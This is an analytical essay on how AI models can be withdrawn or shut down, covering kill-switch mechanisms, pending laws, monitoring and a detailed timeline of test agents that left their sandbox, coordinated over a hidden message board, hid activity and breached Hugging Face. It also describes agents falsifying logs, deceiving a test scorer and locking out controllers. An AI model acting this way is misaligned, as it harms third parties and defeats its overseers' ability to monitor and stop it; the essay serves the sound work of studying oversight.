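David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else has been built around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Controlling cars would have been easy then, because cities had not yet been reorganised around them, but nobody knew which harms to prevent.

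Naito similarly argues that attachment to an AI model shortens the period in which a developer or regulator can change the model without a damaging backlash. Naito recommends measuring attachment during deployment so that a company can see the end of that period coming.

Goal-reading offers a partial way out of Collingridge's dilemma. People normally learn about a technology's harms by seeing them happen, which takes time and widespread use. An interpretability team could discover a dangerous goal before a model has any customers, when stopping it would cause little loss. With the figures above, a 10% chance of danger is enough to stop a model that nobody depends on, but not one whose withdrawal would cause a loss of 20. So such a finding is most useful just before release, and a developer short of researchers should probably examine its new models before its old ones.

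This doesn't remove the dilemma, because a model's effects depend on more than its goals. O'Brien and colleagues note that users may find new ways to extend a model long after its release, for example by connecting it to other tools. A goal that seemed harmless in a chatbot might then become dangerous. Better methods will also reveal goals that earlier audits missed, and by then hospitals may rely on the models.

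Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so the book recommends decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. For an AI model, this means preparing for withdrawal before anyone has a reason to withdraw it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

So far, someone has always been able to withdraw the model, even if doing so was expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose this ability without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people's ability to refuse to take part gives them bargaining power.

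If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to look after them. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm saves money by replacing its staff with AI, and if it refuses, it may lose business to competitors that have done so. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies may pay more attention to them than to voters. Changes in one area can reinforce changes in another, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that the eventual loss of human influence could be irreversible and catastrophic.

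The argument doesn't depend on any model having a dangerous goal. The harm would come from how organisations use the models and compete with one another, so interpretability researchers could examine every model in use, correctly find no dangerous goals, and still miss the problem.

One reply is that trustworthy AI systems would help people protect themselves. Citizens could ask their own systems to explain what was happening, find policies that would stop it, and help them organise. They would still have votes and property while the change was under way, so they would have to ignore many warnings before losing control. On this view, ensuring that models faithfully serve their users solves most of the problem.

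The reply is persuasive about ignorance but less so about competition. A company may understand that everyone would be better off if firms kept more people in charge, and still be unable to afford to do so alone. How much this matters depends on whether governments can make rules that bind all competitors, and whether they do so while voters still have enough influence to demand them.

In the three withdrawals, institutions gave up models they valued, which counts against the idea that reliance quickly becomes irreversible. But they mostly replaced one AI model with another, which doesn't show that they could manage without any. Fable 5 users could go back to Opus 4.8, GPT-4o users moved to its successors, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. The staff who went back to Excel came closest to doing without AI, and an official described the change as wasteful.

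### Keeping withdrawal affordable

The simplest preparation is to keep an older model ready. Opus 4.8 served this purpose in June 2026. OpenAI lets organisations turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt to new ones, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The imaginary company could promise its hospitals that the previous version would always be available, with enough computing power reserved to run it for all of them.

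However, an older model, like an earlier copy, may share the dangerous goal, so the interpretability team should examine the fallback as carefully as the current model. A competitor's model may be less likely to share the goal, but the team can't look inside it. For the most critical tasks, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on less capable systems or human operators. The hospital needs to keep enough of these operators on staff and in practice.

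A fallback has little value if customers can't switch to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, recommends that companies list every system that calls a model, directly or through other software. It also recommends checking what happens when the model is unavailable and whether any system moves to the newest version automatically. Before switching, companies may need to test the substitute again and confirm that contracts and data rules allow its use. Systems are easier to move if their instructions and records are stored separately from the model and don't rely on its quirks, but customers may then have to give up some features that only one model offers.

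O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that the developer tell customers in advance, and state in its contracts, that it may restrict or remove a model. The imaginary company could then act without first asking its lawyers whether it was allowed to. Naito recommends keeping both the old and new models available for a short period, which would help attached users, but only if the old model is safe enough to leave running.

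Using the earlier figures, suppose such preparations reduce the cost of withdrawal from 100 to 20. A company with perfect knowledge withdraws the one model in ten that is dangerous and saves 80 each time, so the preparations are worth 8 on average. A company that starts with a 10% chance of danger and learns nothing more leaves the model running in either case, so the preparations are worth nothing to it. Goal-reading and fallbacks are therefore worth more together than separately. Preparations also let a company act on weaker evidence, because the chance of danger needed to justify withdrawal falls from 52.4% to 14.3%.

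These savings depend on the fallback working, so customers need to rehearse the switch. A hospital could run its appointments on the substitute for one day every few months, count the errors and note which tasks its staff had to do by hand. The developer could use the results to estimate how much disruption a withdrawal would cause. It would also learn which hospitals needed help before it had to decide in a hurry whether to withdraw a dangerous model.

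## Who can force a shutdown, and by what means

Rehearsals and fallbacks help a developer that wants to withdraw its model. But the imaginary company might refuse, because its executives doubt the finding or fear the cost. It might also be unable to act, because another firm runs the model or the model has tampered with the company's controls. Someone else would then have to force a shutdown, and would need both the technical means and the legal authority to interrupt the model.

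### Where someone can interrupt a running model

Whoever controls any one of the things a hosted model depends on can interrupt it, at least for a while. Requests arrive under a customer's account. Software passes them to the model and carries out the actions it chooses, and a network carries the traffic. The model runs on chips in a data centre, which usually draws its power from the grid.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes emergency shutdowns at levels ranging from hardware to software and communications. It calls whoever has technical control of a level the "intervention owner". This may be someone other than the technology's developer or owner. Each level allows narrow and broad actions, and the broader ones disrupt more people. The table applies this idea to the imaginary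 company's model.

| Place | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer, or a firm that resells access | Block one customer | Block every customer |
| Software | The developer, or the firm running the model | End one session | Stop every copy on that firm's servers |
| Network | Internet carriers and data-centre operators | Block one address | Cut a whole site off from the internet |
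| Chip | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands, whoever is using them |
| Data centre | Its operator | Switch off one group of machines | Close the site, including other customers' work |
| Power supply | The utility or grid operator | Cut off one building | Cut off the surrounding area |

Some tools already work at the account and software levels. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. The product then blocks the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. MuleSoft promises that the shutdown will hold even if the agent tries to evade it. But the operator is the business that uses the agent, so the product does little for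 an outsider who needs to overrule that business.

Chips could give outsiders more direct control. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested making each data-centre chip stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. According to Scribner, versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate.

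Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents require different shutdown mechanisms. To stop a malicious customer, a developer may only need to block an address or an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader actions by the owners of different mechanisms. Before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, and how to check that it has worked.

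Knowing the model's goal mainly helps officials choose the least disruptive way to stop it, such as the network restriction discussed earlier. They would still need to know which machines the model is running on and whom to call.

### Six steps, and how each can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out an escalating series of responses to an out-of-control AI system. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

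| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
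| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre operators | Many private parties must act, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

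Some of these weaknesses have already appeared. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents under test may be able to get around monitoring, and cases of agents obtaining and using credentials their operators didn't know about.

In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. It also creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of credentials to cancel. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs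 on. The remaining parties that could force a shutdown are the data-centre operator, the network carriers and the power company.

Knowing the original model's goals might even mislead people in this case, because the firm's further training could have changed those goals. An interpretability team would need to examine the agent that was running, and only the firm or whoever controlled the machines could give the team access.

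If each of the six steps failed half the time, independently of the others, all six would fail together about 1.6% of the time. But Colgan and colleagues warn that an adversarial system would try to make several fail at once. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that would carry it out, and falsify the monitoring data. Unless the system has also interfered with the interpretability tools, internal evidence could help responders because it doesn't depend on the system's own logs.

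### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough. They think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

The obstacle to cutting an AI's power is mainly legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). Power grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing, and their drafters did not plan for activity in one building that could threaten people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually obtain a court order under existing law, but the AI agent might have time to copy itself elsewhere first.

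Even a lawful power cut might not stop the model. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials already rely on this backup power for other purposes. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that the department wanted East Coast data centres to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning. To stop a model, officials would have to get the generators switched off too. They would normally need the operator's help, and an operator willing to help could turn off the machines directly.

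Officials would also have to find where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

The paper covers only US domestic authority and systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move before people find it and issue an order. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The finding therefore matters most for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify.

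The earlier figures show how an unreliable shutdown reduces the value of goal-reading. Suppose the model is in use, a shutdown causes 20 in disruption, and an order stops a dangerous model in time with probability q. If the order fails, people suffer both the disruption and the full loss of 200. Ordering the shutdown of a model known to be dangerous then improves the expected result by 200q − 20. Someone who starts with a 10% chance of danger and knows nothing more would leave the model running, so

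value of knowing = 0.1 × (200q − 20) = 20q − 2

or zero if q is below 0.1. With a perfectly reliable shutdown, the value is 18. If three parties must all act in time, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, q is about 0.51 and the value falls to 8.2.

### What the law allows

The US government used export-control powers meant for other purposes to bring about the Fable 5 suspension. The next table compares laws and proposals that deal with AI models directly.

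| Jurisdiction | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No |
| California: November 2026 recommendations | The state | An emergency | No |
| United Kingdom | Nobody under a dedicated kill-switch law | None set | No: the government rejected the idea |
| European Union: AI Act | European Commission, through a request backed by fines | A restriction or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

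Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It applies to companies that offer others systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. In an August interview republished by his office (2026), Lieu argued that Congress should pass the bill this year because AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. Hall found that the bill was still in committee in mid-September, and it has not become law.

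The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, warn users where possible, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. Keeping the weights would let researchers continue studying the model's goals after it stopped.

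A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order, which a company could less easily treat as a business expense.

The bill would probably not cover the firm in the Brown example, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent. The developer has no control over the machines. The Secretary could change the definition of a covered company by rule, but would still need a way to compel the data-centre operator or the carriers if the firm refused. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

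Congress has other proposals before it, none of which has become law. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would set up broader federal oversight of the development and deployment of the most advanced AI. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill and one from Representative Kean among the recent kill-switch proposals.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including how to require a kill switch. The order itself gives nobody the power to stop a model. Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of the same measures two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names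 four advisers and lists ideas under consideration, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to prepare verified shutdown procedures for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These measures would require new state legislation.

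Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The article's full title includes the objection that these superintelligences would come from the United States. A British switch would give the government little control over a model running on American servers. The government could block access within Britain, but the model would keep running.

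Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, with independent experts if it wishes, and request access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no means of switching a model off itself, and a model withdrawn from the European market could keep running for customers elsewhere.

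### Whether a dangerous goal would be evidence enough

Internal evidence of a dangerous goal might meet the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered incident even if the model had harmed nobody. One type of covered incident is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other types, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, require no damage. The definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

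However, the Secretary must determine that the incident has already occurred outside structured testing, so a goal seen only in tests of an unreleased model would not be enough. For a model in use, much would depend on how "pursues" is interpreted. The imaginary company's model is working towards copying itself but has not yet had a good opportunity. Government lawyers could argue that it pursues the goal whenever it looks for a way out while doing a customer's work. The company's lawyers could reply that a tendency to act, given the chance, is not yet pursuit. Activations recorded during real work would help the government more than an audit would, because they could show the goal influencing the model outside a test.

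The rule on concealed intentions raises a similar problem. A model might write harmless-looking reasoning while its activations revealed a plan to escape. This could count as concealment if a monitor was reading that reasoning. But a model that leaves something unsaid is not necessarily hiding it, and the Claude models that recognised tests without saying so show that such omissions may be common.

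Elsewhere, the bill does address risk by making the Secretary consider, when writing the rules, whether to require companies to be able to respond to a "credible risk" of an incident with graduated measures, such as slowing the model down. But the power to issue emergency orders still depends on a past incident. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office described that power more broadly, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If Congress adopted this wording, the government could act on a dangerous goal before the model had pursued it, provided the model was capable of causing the harm.

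The bill also does not specify how strong the evidence must be. A company could challenge a reading by citing the false details in autoencoder descriptions or Šekrst and Geld's objections to the method. The Secretary would then have to choose between experts. An order would be easier to defend if independent evaluators could repeat the analysis on the same weights.

A reporting rule in the bill could discourage companies from looking for unintended goals in their models. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If its interpretability team found that a released model was pursuing an unintended goal, the company might have to report it, while a competitor that had never looked inside its own model would have nothing to report. Requiring every large developer to examine its models' internals in the same way would remove that advantage.

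RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Definitions of the term also differ. Under RAND's definition, which Colgan and colleagues adopt, loss of control occurs only when human oversight has failed to adequately constrain the AI. A model with a known dangerous goal would not meet this definition while its developer could still stop it, but it might meet the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

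European law is easier to apply before any harm occurs. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" damage to public safety, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce such a risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. Convincing evidence from a model's internals could support that concern, especially if tests also showed that the model had the skills to achieve its goal. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. So if an interpretability team found the goal at that stage, when it was easiest to contain, the Commission might not yet have the power to act.

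### Misuse, accidents and sabotage

The title of a July 2026 *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, states the most extreme form of the objection to kill switches. Milder versions deserve an answer even from people who think some kind of switch is necessary.

An official with the power to order a shutdown could use it to punish a company or favour its competitors. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern. An order based on evidence from inside the model would be particularly hard for the public to judge, because few outsiders could examine the model.

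Lieu and Moran's bill contains some protection against abuse. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the order would stay in force during reconsideration. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company could be offline for a week before reconsideration ended. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few days would reduce the scope for abuse without delaying an emergency stop.

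Vermeer worries more about people failing to use a switch. A shutdown disrupts a company's operations and puts it at a competitive disadvantage, so the company may hesitate even when stopping the model is technically easy. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. Such a plan could state which internal findings would justify a shutdown and who could order it if the chief executive objected.

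Accidental stoppages are a serious problem for automatic switches. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which needs one message a minute, and one message in a million goes missing. Of the 144 million messages sent each day, about 144 would be lost, and each loss would stop a chip needlessly. Engineers could largely prevent this by stopping a chip only after it had missed several messages in a row, although this would delay a real emergency shutdown by a few minutes. That would not help if the central transmitter broke down, because every chip would miss its messages at the same time. Hospitals that relied on the chips would need a fallback that did not depend on the same signal.

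Under the bill, the Secretary is to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules for orders that people give. The graduated measures mentioned in the bill include moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These could limit the damage from a false alarm, but only if the customers had prepared for the change.

Attackers could also try to take over the switch. Someone who controlled a national system of chip licences could disable hospitals, banks and government computers at the same time. A dangerous model might attack the switch to keep itself running. The Washington Examiner piece describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A software switch protected by the same passwords would be useless against it.

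Designers could reduce both dangers by separating the switch from the system it controls, requiring two people to approve a large shutdown, and giving each data centre its own manual cutoff. An attacker who captured one cutoff could not then shut down all the data centres. But officials trying to stop a model running in twenty data centres would have to reach twenty operators, any of whom might be asleep, unconvinced or in another country.

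## Stopping a model before it finishes acting

Each of those calls takes time, and the model keeps working until the last operator has acted. To prevent serious harm, people have to finish four tasks first. Someone has to notice a sign of trouble, and someone has to work out what it means. A person with authority then has to decide to stop the model, and staff have to carry out the decision on every running copy. They succeed only if

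time to notice + time to interpret + time to decide + time to carry out < time to serious harm

Both sides of the condition are times measured from the first sign, so the left-hand side is the response time. The chance that this condition holds is q from the earlier shutdown example, the chance that an order stops a dangerous model in time.

Perfect interpretability directly shortens only the time a company needs to notice a problem and interpret it. Suppose noticing takes 20 hours, interpreting 10, deciding what to do 8 and carrying out the decision 4, for a total of 42 hours. A team that could read the model's goal instantly would cut this to 12 hours. That is fast enough if the harm takes a day, but not if it takes six hours. Clearer evidence might also speed up the decision, though Greenblatt's argument about executives suggests that internal evidence alone often won't.

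### From the first signs to the breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can measure the delays.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with more safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198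 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The first warning sign came during training on 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents on an internal software service that OpenAI had not intended for communication. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

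The agents' heavy use of the service made it fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July.

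Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests that afternoon, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack.

| Period | Length | Main cause of the delay |
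|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) until an internal team sees the activity (about 26 May) | 14 days | Noticing |
| That observation until the security alert (27 June) | 32 days | Interpreting |
| Advice not to stop the run (27 June) until OpenAI takes the service offline (5 July) | 8 days | Deciding |
| First breach of Hugging Face (11 July) until the next alert (19 July) | 8 days | Noticing |
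| That alert (12:03) until staff begin stopping the tests (17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes | Interpreting and deciding |
| First stops (19 July) until the last known version is shut down (29 July) | 10 days | Carrying out |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. OpenAI does not explain what the internal team did with its observation in May, so a report that never reached the right person may account for part of the 32 days. The eight days after 27 June count as time spent deciding because the responders already knew the main facts. Restarting the tests on 7 July, four days before the breach, was a further decision.

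Staff had noticed the agents' behaviour about 46 days before the breach, so OpenAI lost most of its chance to prevent the attack by interpreting that behaviour slowly and making poor decisions. Perfect knowledge of the model might have saved the 32 days, but it would not by itself have changed the advice given on 27 June.

The final ten days show why stopping a model can take so long. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family by 23 July, but it did not end all training and use of the main research model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had seen little use. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out, so this delay did not prolong the breach. But a developer can't stop a version it has forgotten, so a current list of every running version would make the next shutdown faster.

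### How fast the agents worked

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents divided up the work, with some coordinators assigning tasks to others.

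Confidential data first left Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later the agents were sharing working credentials for those systems. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

A team that learned of the attack only when it began would have had 26 minutes to keep those credentials from spreading. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours to get from an alert to the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's own stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account.

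Luck may have shortened the attack. METR found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process probably ended them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stop can't have been a deliberate response.

METR's figures are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their published findings. They could not question the research model. They had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had sometimes been misleading. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the delays in the table come from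 OpenAI's own account. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### What nobody read and what people misjudged

Much of the evidence was in the reasoning that the models wrote out in plain English as they worked. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. OpenAI found that the models also wrote very openly about trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. But the company had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding work, not on training and testing. When OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run, it found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent as the run went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

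Better interpretability tools would not have solved this problem, because an autoencoder that turned the models' activations into English would only have added to the text that nobody was reading. Internal evidence can still help decide what deserves attention. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system that starts with activation probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for warning signs. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation follow before people get involved.

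The responders of 27 June, by contrast, looked at the evidence but misjudged it. Knowing the agents' goal might not have helped them much, because the goal was to pass a test, which sounds harmless. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. To see the danger, the responders also needed to know what the agents would do to pass.

That knowledge would have been most useful between 5 and 7 July. OpenAI treated the compromised service mainly as a security fault and repaired it, but the agents were as persistent as before, and anyone who knew that would have expected them to look for another way out. The finding would also have had to reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication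 or even know that the message board existed.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had also told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen messages containing the employees' concerns, but the employees spoke anonymously. If their account is right, the company's leaders knew of the general weakness and accepted it to keep to the schedule.

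OpenAI was able to stop a model in another case, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). Staff saw new kinds of failure while trying out a long-running model inside the company, so OpenAI paused access. It then added tests and monitoring before restoring access to a limited group. Pausing a small internal trial was probably much less disruptive for the company than delaying tests that a product launch depended on.

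### Would an earlier alarm have been enough?

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the breach. This is plausible, because agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and obtained the first data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. An alarm at any point in the first two days would fit the estimate, and would have come more than nine days before the actual alert of 19 July. If staff had then responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have started stopping the tests at least 18 hours before the breach.

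OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate, and METR didn't check it. OpenAI had also studied the incident closely by then, and it is easier to recognise a kind of misbehaviour after seeing an example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses real cases in open-ended use.

A timely alarm does not help if the people who receive it decide to carry on. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the alarm in OpenAI's estimate.

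### Authorising a stop in advance

A company can decide faster by settling beforehand what will trigger a stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

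On 27 June, the responders asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping a test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false, which they could not have done because the agents really were moving through the network. Unlike the kill-switch bills in Congress, such a rule needs no new legal powers, but the company's leaders can weaken it when a deadline approaches.

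The two targets add up to an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. That would have been fast enough if the alarm had sounded on 8 July, three days before the breach, but too slow if the first alarm had come with the breach itself, because the credentials were already circulating 26 minutes later. Stops authorised in advance therefore work best when they respond to early signs, but these are also more likely to be innocent.

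Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and ten of them are doing something dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises nine genuine alarms and about 100 false ones a day, so about 8% of the alarms are genuine. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, reviewing them all takes about 55 hours a day, or full shifts for seven people.

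The developer could instead stop every flagged agent automatically. This would interrupt about 11 harmless agents for each dangerous one, so it is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous agent prevents more than about 11 times the harm caused by interrupting a harmless one. The policy is easy to justify for test runs, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but much harder to justify for the imaginary company's hospitals, where a false alarm could lead to lost appointments.

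A second check could reduce false alarms. If it independently confirmed 90% of the genuine alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 8 genuine and 10 false alarms would remain each day, so about 45% would be genuine. But the second check takes time, and two monitors that read the same written reasoning may make the same mistakes.

Interpretability could help more here than the four-part condition suggests. If a tool could read goals with almost no false alarms, a company could let it stop agents automatically, and deciding would take almost no time. The company would still have to choose this policy in advance and be able to stop the agents.

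OpenAI already stops some of its customers' agents automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent does not undo that action. False alarms are more disruptive because there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. For some kinds of request, the system can only send an alert. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

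### Lessons from stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have long experience with stops authorised in advance. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, trading normally halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Because these thresholds are already set, nobody has to argue for a halt while prices are falling. The exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020 and reopened each time. It is hard to tell how much the halts helped, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

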